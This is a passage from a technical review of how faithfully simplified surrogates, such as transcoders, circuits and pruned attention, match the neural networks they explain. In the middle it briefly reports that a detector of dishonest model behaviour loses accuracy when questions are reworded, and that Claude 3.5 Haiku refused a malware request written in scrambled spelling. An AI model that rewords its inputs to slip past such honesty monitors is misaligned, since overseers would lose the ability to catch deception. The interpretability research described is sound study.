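*Hallucination-R1* (2026) generates paraphrases to test factual answers and counts a failure when any of five paraphrases turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase but still failed under this worst-case rule.

There is less evidence on the newest models. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the structural novelty of creative answers, tried five hand-written rewordings of its prompt, with ten responses to each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 on the original prompt and between 2.13 and 5.07 on the rewordings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Astra on the original prompt (4.26) but lower on one rewording (4.50 against 5.07). With ten responses per wording, some of this variation is chance. One rewording also raised the scores of all four models tested, so it may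 simply have been a better request for novelty.

Because rewording alone can change an answer, an experiment that removes a piece of meaning needs a paraphrase as a control. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), models choose what to protect first, for example a cat jumping safely onto a carpet or a porcelain cup falling onto tiles. After stating which of the two faced the greater damage, one model, dots3-note-prev, chose that one 97.1% of the time. The rate was 91.4% when the researchers paraphrased the statement and 81.5% when they replaced it with a neutral one. Without the paraphrase, they would have attributed the whole 15.6-point fall to the missing information, instead of 9.9 points.

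### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

An answer that changes with the wording isn't necessarily an error. Suppose a tester takes an invented ferry rule, has a language model rewrite it three times, and asks after each version whether a 12-year-old has to pay.

| Wording | Words inserted, deleted or replaced | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 12 travel free. | 0 | Yes |
| Passengers younger than 12 pay no fare. | 6 | Yes |
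| A child who has not yet turned 12 pays nothing to travel. | 11 | Yes |
| Children aged 12 and under travel free. | 3 | No |

The last version keeps every word of the original but changes the rule. A model that answers all four versions correctly will answer "no" to the last one, so a metamorphic test that assumes the wordings are equivalent will report an error. The same test will pass a model that answers "yes" to all four, although "yes" is wrong for the last one.

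Comparing a network with its surrogate avoids this problem, as it does for images whose label changes. But the tester still has to check whether the meaning has changed before attributing a difference to style, because the surrogate may have missed a real change in the rule.

Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases in two ways. GPT-4.1-mini, which had also written them, judged whether each one asked for the same thing as the original. A second model then tested whether the two texts entailed each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Both directions matter in the ferry example. If children aged 12 and under travel free, then so do children under 12, so a test in that direction alone would accept the altered rule. The reverse does not hold, because the original rule does not give 12-year-olds free travel.

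Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, one of the factual sets, but on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a mathematics set. Including paraphrases lowered all 13 models' average accuracy on GSM8K by 3.3 to 6.4 points, and paraphrases that changed a question's meaning may account for part of that drop.

A stricter check supports this suspicion for the best models. When Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the share of GSM8K questions on which a model's original result differed from its most common one fell from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama-3 8B it hardly changed, from 13.68% to 13.10%. The overall pattern survives the stricter check, as they conclude, but between a third and a half of the apparent instability disappeared for these two GPT models.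 Testing a strong model therefore requires cleaner paraphrases than testing a weak one.

In *Say It Another Way* (2025), people annotated 4,452 machine-made paraphrases and found that quality was inconsistent across the five candidates for each input. The paper concludes that filtering is essential.

*SPARTA* (2025) reports that the language models used as filters often accepted rewrites so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. In response, the researchers made the instructions more precise, kept only rewrites with the top score, and discarded those too far in meaning from the original.

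Another common check turns the original sentence and its paraphrase into lists of numbers and measures the angle between them. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) treats similarities of 64% to 72% as a sign that its paraphrases of mathematical statements largely kept their meaning. That is weak evidence, because changing one condition can change a theorem while leaving the two statements very similar overall.

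A model trained to recognise duplicate questions can miss a word that changes a question's meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa that was 91.3% accurate on a standard set of question pairs. It failed on 78% of pairs that differed by an important modifier, such as "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" If used to filter paraphrases, it would let through many that changed the question.

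### Measuring the size of a change

A tester can darken an image one level at a time and record when two models begin to disagree. Text is discrete, so no wording lies halfway between "under 12" and "12 and under". Gradient ascent can't be applied directly to words, since a small step away from one word's numerical representation usually doesn't land on another word. *SPARTA* instead searches the smoothly varying numerical codes of a text autoencoder and turns each code back into a sentence, though the sentences still change by whole words.

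Changes to text also have no agreed measure of size. In the ferry example, the rewrite with the fewest edits is the only one that changes the rule. He and colleagues compare "He went to the store" with "Store he the went to". One standard measure, based only on the words used, gives a distance of 0, while another, which counts the characters that have to change, gives 14.

Testers sometimes rank changes by kind instead, assuming that replacing single words is milder than restructuring a sentence. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) provides evidence against that assumption. The paper evaluates a linear detector that uses a network's internal activations to tell honest from dishonest behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions. For the network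 Llama-3.1-8B, word substitution lowered the score to 0.587, about as much as restructuring (0.593) or translation there and back (0.579).

A tester can report, for each kind of rewrite, the share of valid rewrites on which the network and its surrogate give different outputs. This share depends on which rewrites the tester generated. Tests with fog can find the lowest density at which the two models' outputs differ, but tests with rewrites have no equivalent threshold.

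## Simplified transformers compared with the original on new structures

The size of a change is easier to measure in a sequence of brackets than in an English sentence, because a tester can count the brackets and see how deeply they nest. A short rule also determines which bracket may close next. Friedman and colleagues used bracket sequences and program code to compare a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, with simplified versions of it. The simplified versions imitated the original well on familiar structures but less well on new ones. On deeply nested brackets, a simplified version predicted correctly more often than the original.

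### Four ways to go beyond the training data

In a balanced-bracket language (a Dyck language), every opened bracket must close, and the most recently opened bracket must close first. For example, `([]{})` is valid, but `([)]` is not, because the round bracket closes while the square one is still open.

The network reads a sequence from left to right and predicts the next symbol. After `([]{`, a bracket of any type could open, but only the curly bracket can close. To predict the closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be many symbols back.

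Two sequences have the same structure if they open and close brackets in the same pattern, whatever the bracket types. Friedman and colleagues tested the models on structures seen in training but with different bracket types, on new structures, on longer sequences and on deeper nesting. The table gives an invented example of each, for a training set that contained only the sequence in the first row. Depth is the number of brackets open at the same time.

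| Set | Example | Length | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | `([]{})` | 6 | 2 |
| Known structure, other bracket types | `{()[]}` | 6 | 2 |
| New structure | `([]){}` | 6 | 2 |
| Longer sequence | `([]{})([]{})` | 12 | 2 |
| Deeper nesting | `([{()}])` | 8 | 4 |

These categories overlap. A sequence nested to depth d needs at least 2d brackets, so deeper sequences tend to be longer, and a sequence deeper than any in the training data always has a new structure.

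### The network and its three simplifications

The bracket network has two layers. Its central operation is attention, which determines how much information each position takes from the positions before it. At the current position, the network calculates a list of numbers called a query. It also calculates a list called a key for every position it can use. A position receives more weight when its key matches the query:

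weight of position i = e^(q · kᵢ) / (sum of e^(q · kⱼ) over all available positions j)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key at position i, and q · kᵢ means multiplying these two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Real transformers also divide this score by a constant. The weights add up to 1.

Two layers are enough for the bracket task in principle. The first can compute the depth at each position from the numbers of brackets opened and closed so far, and the second can use the depth to find the bracket that has to close next.

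One way to simplify the network is to use singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which its keys and queries vary most on a set of examples, and keep only those. A researcher can then plot the keys and look for a pattern, such as an ordering by depth. A second method, clustering, groups similar keys and queries and replaces each key or query with the centre of its group. A third method gives all the attention to the position with the highest weight, so a person can describe the attention as a link from one bracket to another.

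The rest of the network is unchanged, so these surrogates are much closer to the original than a decision tree fitted to its outputs would be. One might expect them to generalize as the original does.

Friedman and colleagues measured how often the original and simplified models made the same prediction. They also used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two whole sets of probabilities, P and Q:

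JSD(P, Q) = ½ × K(P, M) + ½ × K(Q, M)

M is the average of P and Q, and K(P, M) is the sum of P(s) × log₂(P(s) / M(s)) over all options s. The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Suppose the original gives `)` a probability of 0.9 and `]` a probability of 0.1, while the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models predict `)`, so they agree, but the divergence is about 0.09. The formula also works for attention weights, since they too add up to 1.

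### How closely the simplified models matched

The simplified model used only four dimensions of the keys and queries, yet it made almost the same predictions as the original on known structures, even with different bracket types. From this result alone, one could reasonably conclude that those four dimensions contain nearly everything the attention needs.

Agreement was lower on the other test sets. The original sometimes handled the new sequences correctly when the simplified model failed, but on deeper nesting the simplified model could do better. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, warns of an "illusion of understanding" when researchers check an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it.

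The problem also occurs outside the artificial bracket task. Friedman and colleagues trained a transformer to complete Java code and simplified it with similar methods. The simplified models matched the original more closely on Java than on programming languages the original had not been trained on.

Some of this gap could arise even if a simplification distorted attention equally on every input, though the surrogate would still be less faithful on the new ones. Networks are often less certain on unfamiliar inputs, and a small distortion changes the top prediction more easily when two options are almost tied. A tester can check this by comparing the attention weights of the original and simplified models. If the weights also diverge more on the new inputs, uncertainty in the final prediction cannot fully explain the gap.

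### Why familiar data can select the wrong directions

Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the keys and queries vary along them on the examples a researcher supplies. A direction with little variation may still be essential for some answers, and one that hardly mattered on those examples may be important on new ones.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how low-variation directions can matter, and suggests this as one possible source of the gaps in the bracket study. The researchers examined a small network that had learned one easy and one hard feature of its inputs. Two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four components. If most familiar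 inputs require only the easy feature, a two-dimensional surrogate will seem faithful until it is tested on inputs that require the hard one.

The strongest directions can also change with the data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* proves a limit on how far they can move:

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ (2 / γ) × ‖M_new − M_old‖

Each M is a matrix of average products between pairs of activation values, on either the old or the new data. Each Π is the projection onto the r strongest directions of its M, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of the difference between two matrices. The number γ is the difference in strength, on the old data, between the weakest direction kept and the strongest one dropped. When those two are almost equally strong, γ is small, and a slight change in the data could alter which directions are kept. The formula gives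 an upper limit, so a large change in the data may still leave the directions unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows how keeping the wrong direction increases the loss. Suppose that, on new inputs, the average squared activation is 9 along the strongest direction and 1 along the other. Keeping only the strongest direction loses 1 of the total of 10. Keeping only a direction chosen on the old inputs, 30 degrees from the strongest, loses 1 + (9 − 1) × sin² 30° = 3.

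The researchers saw this pattern in a small two-layer network. They fitted an explainer to its activations on the original inputs, then rotated and rescaled the inputs by increasing amounts. The mismatch between the directions and the error in rebuilding the activations both grew. But lost activation is only an indirect measure of changed outputs, because a large loss in one direction may have no effect on the output, while the output may depend heavily on a small signal in another direction.

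Clustering can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the familiar keys form ten groups, one for each depth from 1 to 10. A bracket at depth 12 has no group of its own, so the simplified model might treat it as depth 10. The original model's key for depth 12 may still be distinct enough for the model to find the right bracket.

### When the surrogate does better than the network

A surrogate could also outperform its network on longer or deeper sequences, because simplification may remove a weakness of the original. Suppose the correct bracket has an attention score of 5 and every other position has a score of 0 (illustrative values, not measurements from the bracket study). With 20 other positions, the correct bracket receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20), or 88% of the attention weight. With 200, it receives only 43%, and information from the wrong positions may change the prediction. A surrogate that attends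 only to the highest-scoring position would still give the correct bracket all the weight.

Such a model might be a good replacement for the network, but correcting the network's mistakes makes it less faithful, as it does with compressed copies. A developer who studies the surrogate will overestimate the network and may use the network on inputs it cannot handle. Choosing among surrogates by accuracy makes this mistake more likely, because the most accurate surrogate may be the one that does not reproduce the network's failures.

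When the original network generalizes but the surrogate does not, a developer who relies on the surrogate underestimates the network. This is usually safer than overestimating it, but the developer could spend weeks looking for a fault that exists only in the surrogate.

### Fixed test sets and transformation families

The bracket test sets share some features with a transformation family. Replacing every round bracket with a square one changes the correct answer from `)` to `]`, so a tester knows how the output should change. Length and depth can be adjusted, like the density of fog. A tester could add one pair of brackets at a time around a seed sequence and record the depth at which the network and surrogate first disagree.

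Friedman and colleagues used fixed test sets and did not search for sequences on which the models disagree. The average over a fixed set shows how often the models disagree on sequences of that kind, but not where disagreement begins. It also mixes the effects of depth, length and structure. A tester could separate these effects by changing one seed sequence in controlled steps.

Switching from Java to another language is less like a transformation family, because no setting gradually changes one language into the other. A tester could get matched pairs by expressing the same function in both languages, though translation may change many features of the code at once.

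*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also calls detecting generalization failures on unfamiliar data a significant challenge for current interpretability. It suggests measuring how stable a network's internal representations are under local transformations of the input, which requires only a suitable choice of transformations. For a surrogate, though, stability alone would be poor evidence of fidelity, since two models can both be stable and give different answers.

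### Networks with the same familiar answers and different rules

A later bracket experiment shows how little the answers on familiar data may reveal. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of round brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training data:

- The counting rule accepts a sequence if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
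- The nesting rule also requires that, at every point in the sequence, no more brackets have closed than opened.

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`. They differ on `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but closes one before it is opened. The researchers left all sequences of this kind out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test.

Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences. On the test sequences, some networks followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule, depending partly on the number of layers and the random starting weights.

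Either rule could serve as a very simple surrogate, although Li and colleagues did not use them that way. The counting rule would agree with any of the 270 networks on at least 99% of familiar sequences, but it would agree with a network that follows the nesting rule perfectly on 0% of the test sequences. If nesting is the correct rule, the counting surrogate would underestimate that network, and a nesting surrogate would overestimate a network that only counts.

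A small group of one-layer networks accepted test sequences that started with an opening bracket and rejected the others, which neither rule predicts. They could not have relied on this shortcut for familiar sequences, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ones and would have limited their accuracy to about 75%. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut remains from an early stage of training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs. If a surrogate were fitted to the networks' answers on familiar sequences, the data would contain no evidence of the shortcut.

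The networks' attention patterns on familiar sequences were a better guide to their behavior on the test sequences than their answers were. Some attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from all others. Networks in which a head did this on familiar sequences were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test sequences.

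To check whether these patterns caused the behaviour, the researchers replaced all attention with equal weights on the available positions. Accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the test sequences changed substantially. It fell in networks whose heads always gave more weight to the early closings and rose in networks with heads whose pattern depended on how the sequence ended. So the second pattern made networks worse at following the nesting rule, even though it predicted that rule. Across the networks, the effects on familiar and test sequences correlated at only 0.24.

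Equal attention is a drastic simplification, so this result nearly replicates the earlier study. The simplified networks seemed almost unchanged on familiar data, but on new structures they did worse than the originals in some cases and better in others. Although Li and colleagues measured accuracy instead of agreement, a change in accuracy means that some answers changed.

The effect did not appear in their second task, in which 79 language models turned statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will sleep", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb starts the question with "Can", while a model that follows the grammar starts with "Will". An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model used on new sentences, but removing it barely changed the answers.

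These results support looking inside a network for clues to how it will generalize. They are less directly useful to someone with a single network, because learning which patterns went with which rule required training whole populations of networks. Even then, a quarter of the heads of the second type changed their pattern on the test sequences, so a description based on familiar data would have been wrong for them.

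Sometimes a network can be translated exactly and the translation then simplified. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does this for small transformers trained on formal problems. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Under an assumption that makes one component of the network linear, the method produces a program with exactly the same outputs as the network. It then removes parts of the program while keeping its behaviour matched to the network's, and often ends with a short program that a person can read.

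If the assumption holds, the exact program has no fidelity gap on any input, but the shortened program could still have one on inputs that nobody checked. Long inputs are worth testing because a short program may keep working at lengths where the network fails.

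## Sparse replacement models of language models

Researchers have translated some small transformers into short, readable programs. With larger language models, they can instead build a replacement model, a surrogate that keeps part of the original network and replaces the rest with something easier to read. How well it matches the original depends heavily on which measure the researchers use and whether they correct its errors before measuring.

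### Five terms and what each one replaces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Each layer of a transformer normally has two main blocks. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each token separately.

An MLP is made of neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) from the AI company Anthropic look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity that ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Copenhagen. The methods are called sparse because only a few of the available features are active at a time.

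| Term | What it does | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuilds the activity at one point in the network from a few features | The activity at that point |
| Transcoder | Predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few features | The calculation inside one MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Reads the input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | The calculations of all the MLPs together |
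| Replacement model | Runs the network with transcoders in place of its MLPs | The network, apart from its attention |
| Circuit | Picks out the components or features that carry out one task, and their connections | The whole network, for that task only |

A transcoder works in two steps, shown here without constant terms:

a = σ(W_enc × x)

ŷ = W_dec × a

The vector x is the MLP's input, and W_enc and W_dec are matrices learned during training. The function σ turns weak values into zeros, so the list of feature strengths, a, is mostly zeros. The result ŷ approximates the MLP's true output, y. If only two features are active, with strengths 2 and 0.5, ŷ is twice the first feature's output pattern plus half the second's. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a software library for training these models and gives the cross-layer version, in which each layer's output also includes contributions from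 features in earlier layers.

A sparse autoencoder describes what a network represents at one point. Researchers can use a transcoder to follow features from an MLP's input to its output, because it describes the calculation the MLP performs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

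### How researchers report the match

A transcoder's reconstruction error is the share of the variation in the MLPs' outputs that it does not reproduce (1 − R²). Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

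Errors of this size can build up, because a mistake in one layer changes the input to the next. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model and ran the result without correction, its most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often, and the original's mistakes, which a faithful surrogate has to reproduce.

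*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, on sets of 50 prompts for each stage of the study's task. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ from Anthropic's, so the gap between 50% and 98.7% doesn't show that transcoders improved in a year. The paper also concludes from the 98.7% agreement that poor transcoders weren't the reason it found no circuit of a certain kind at that size. That doesn't follow, because two models can produce the same token through different internal computations.

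A third measure is the rise in cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports rises of about 0.0005 to 0.0035 after a transcoder replaced part of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A rise of 0.0035 lowers the probability of the right token by only about 0.35% of its value, on a typical token. But each transcoder replaced only a small part of the network. Loss also compares the surrogate with the text instead of with the original network, so new mistakes and corrected old ones can cancel out, as they can in the accuracy of a compressed copy.

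*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore separates reconstruction of each MLP's output from replacement, which concerns the behaviour of the whole model. It measures replacement by how often the surrogate and the network have the same top prediction, and by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the surrogate's next-token probabilities from the network's. KL divergence is the K in the formula for Jensen-Shannon divergence. Here it uses natural logarithms, and unlike Jensen-Shannon divergence it has no upper limit. If the network is certain of one token, the divergence is about 0.69 when the surrogate gives that token a probability of 0.5, and about 6.9 when the surrogate gives it 0.001.

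The result also depends on what the transcoders receive as input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares three ways to run the test:

- Replace one MLP and leave every other layer alone.
- Replace all the MLPs, but give each transcoder the clean input that the original network would have produced at that layer.
- Replace all the MLPs and let each transcoder receive the errors of the earlier ones.

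A transcoder that copied each MLP's computation exactly would score about the same on all three tests. If a replacement model does well on the first two but badly on the third, its errors are building up from layer to layer. Only the third test measures how the surrogate behaves when it runs by itself.

### The version corrected for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues did most of their analysis on a different model, the local replacement model, which they built separately for each prompt. They ran the original network on the prompt and calculated the error y − ŷ for each MLP at each token. They added these errors back as constants and fixed the attention weights and scaling factors at the values the network had used. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* makes the same distinction between a full replacement model and a local one that preserves the original MLP outputs.

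The local version's output matches the network's exactly on that prompt, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y. Even a very bad transcoder would produce this match, so it is not evidence of fidelity.

A tester who recalculates the correction for each reworded prompt can never find a disagreement in the outputs. Suppose an MLP's output is 10 on the original prompt and the transcoder predicts 8, so the correction is 2. On a reworded prompt, the MLP's output is 13 and the transcoder predicts 9. With the old correction, the local model gives 11 instead of 13, so the tester sees the mismatch. Recalculating the correction to 4 brings the local model's output to 13 and hides the mismatch.

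The bare model avoids this problem. Keeping the old correction could also work for small changes, such as swapping one name for another with the same number of tokens. It can't be applied directly to a paraphrase of a different length, because each correction belongs to a particular token position. These tests are proposals, not published results.

#### How much of the work the features do

Researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the final prediction. The corrections appear in it as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Two scores describe how much of the graph avoids them:

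- The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the prediction that passes through no error node at any step.
- The completeness score looks at the direct inputs of each node and gives the average share that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the prediction.

On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a set of single-layer transcoders. Their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. A path through several single-layer transcoders has more chances to include an error, which lowers only the replacement score.

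*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. Its new design had the best replacement and completeness scores, but it beat the closest comparable design by only 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. Another design came second on replacement despite having the worst reconstruction error. The paper attributes this ranking to the design being allowed more active features, 452 per token instead of 360. Comparing surrogates by one score can therefore favor a surrogate that is allowed to be more complex.

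#### The same answer by a different route

A graph with few error nodes may still describe the wrong mechanism. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the internal activity of the network and its local replacement model, which agree exactly on an unaltered prompt, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

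Cross-layer transcoders may be especially prone to hiding steps that the network performs. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but the network may actually compute the chain step by step.

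*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties favoured this replacement. In real language models, the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour, but this evidence is preliminary.

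The graph also doesn't explain attention patterns. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the network attended to that word, because the local model takes the attention weights as given. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, now offers graphs from what the research group OpenMOSS calls Complete Replacement Models, which replace attention as well as the MLPs. These models could explain more of the network, but their fidelity needs to be checked separately because they replace more of it.

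### Circuits tested across their own task

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts built from one template and check its average performance on that template. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits matched their networks worst:

- The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "Then, Alicia and Steven had a lot of fun at the hospital. Steven gave a kiss to", where the answer is "Alicia".
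- The docstring circuit predicts which parameter of a Python function comes next in the function's written description.
- The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

To run a circuit alone, they gave the network a prompt but made every connection outside the circuit carry values from a second prompt, called the patch. In the matched version, the patch closely resembled the first prompt, so in the indirect-object task, for example, only the names differed. In the mixed version, any patch from the same task could be paired with any prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the full network and the circuit on a million prompt-patch pairs for each version.

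| Circuit | Patches | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Indirect object | mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the network assigned its answer a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit assigned that answer 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean 0.015%. In the example with Alicia and Steven, one of the worst matched cases, the network correctly predicts "Alicia" and the circuit predicts "Steven". The sentence is neither unusual nor adversarial, and it comes from the same template as the rest.

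The greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst matched pairs, its most likely answers were all allowed. Both circuits had good averages, so the researchers had to look at the worst cases to see that one circuit's failures were serious and the other's were small.

They attribute the indirect-object failures to parts of the network outside the circuit that become active when the sentence involves something romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. The matched results fit this fairly well, since eight of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. In the mixed results, however, four of the ten worst pairs involve a basketball, as many as involve a kiss. The test used only eight objects, so the circuit may do even worse on others.

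#### How much the patch matters

The mean divergence of the indirect-object circuit rises almost ninefold when the patches are mixed. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend mixing because the published explanation of this circuit does not depend on the place or the object, so changing them in the patch should do no harm. The opposing argument is that other researchers found the circuits with matched patches and never claimed that they would work with any other kind. Either way, a circuit's fidelity score depends on both the circuit and the method used to switch off the rest of the model. Seven of the ten worst mixed docstring pairs share one patch, which pushed the circuit towards "file", a word in that patch.

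The mixed figures also call for some caution because they do not always fit the outputs listed for the worst pairs. For one pair with a reported divergence of 13.50, both the network and the circuit rank "Allison" first, which should give a far smaller value. The outputs listed for the matched pairs are consistent with their divergences, so those results are safer evidence.

The paper also gives the number of random prompts a tester needs to bound the divergence on 99% of prompts. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sixth-largest divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This holds for any distribution, but it leaves the worst 1% of prompts unbounded and applies only to the collection the tester samples from.

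For these circuits, that collection was one task with different names, places, objects or numbers filled in. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the wording could easily vary too, for example with "decided to go to" instead of "went to". They expect the mismatch to grow when the wording changes, which is plausible, but they did not compare one wording with another.

### Sparse features in new contexts

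Anthropic's account of where its own method fails includes some evidence on wider changes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found that each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and that features tended to become more specialised as the transcoder grew. An explanation based on the features behind "during" on one prompt may therefore fail on another, even though the network's output is the same.

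In another case, a user asked for malicious software in a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They note that the prompt was very unlike typical text, on which they would expect the transcoder to do better. This single example has no plainly worded version for comparison, so it shows that the features can fail on altered text but not how much alteration causes the failure.

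They varied inputs most systematically in arithmetic, giving Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with whole numbers from 0 to 99 and recording when each feature was active. This corrected mistakes they had made when interpreting features from ordinary text. For example, one feature had seemed to represent any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. The results showed what the features respond to, but not whether the bare replacement model gives the same sums as Haiku.

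*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites reports that sparse autoencoders and circuits often fail to generalize. None of these experiments applies a whole transformation family, such as a set of checked paraphrases or translations, to a seed prompt and compares the bare replacement model with the network on every version.

### What the fidelity of a replacement model has to show

Researchers disagree about how much of this testing a surrogate needs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the stricter position. It treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers queries about a network, where a query can be a prompt or a question about what would happen if someone changed the network's internal activity. The quality of an explanation e is its average error:

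L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) over queries q

D measures the difference between two answers. Researchers should state which queries they average over, which kinds of explanation they considered, how they measure error and how uncertain the result is. Under this view, testing a surrogate on one template justifies trusting it only on that template.

The paper's title refers to a brain-scanning experiment that appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, predicted better than expected whether film reviews were positive. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence until researchers compare it with what the same method finds in a random network. Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same queries.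 When an exact fit is possible, researchers may rule some of them out by adding queries, but never by removing them.

Ameisen and colleagues take the other position and use an attribution graph to suggest a hypothesis, for example that one feature activates another, making a certain word more likely. They then suppress or strengthen the first feature's activity in the original network and check whether the prediction holds. Because the evidence comes from the original network, a replacement model that matches it on half of difficult tokens can still be useful. Across their case studies, the intervention results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

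The positions are partly compatible, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. They conflict over whether a confirmed hypothesis can be used to explain prompts on which nobody has repeated the intervention. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* takes the stricter view and holds that a replacement model should be able to explain the behaviour fully on its own.

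Interventions are an imperfect safeguard. They can test only the mechanisms that the surrogate suggests, so they would not reveal a step hidden in an error node or in the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks were coarse. They usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes it easier to find an effect in the expected direction.

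The stricter position also has difficulties, because researchers can choose a range of queries that favours their explanation, and the framework only requires them to disclose the choice. Even a wide range of prompts may not distinguish a one-step shortcut from the real calculation if both always give the same answer, so the queries would have to include interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem.

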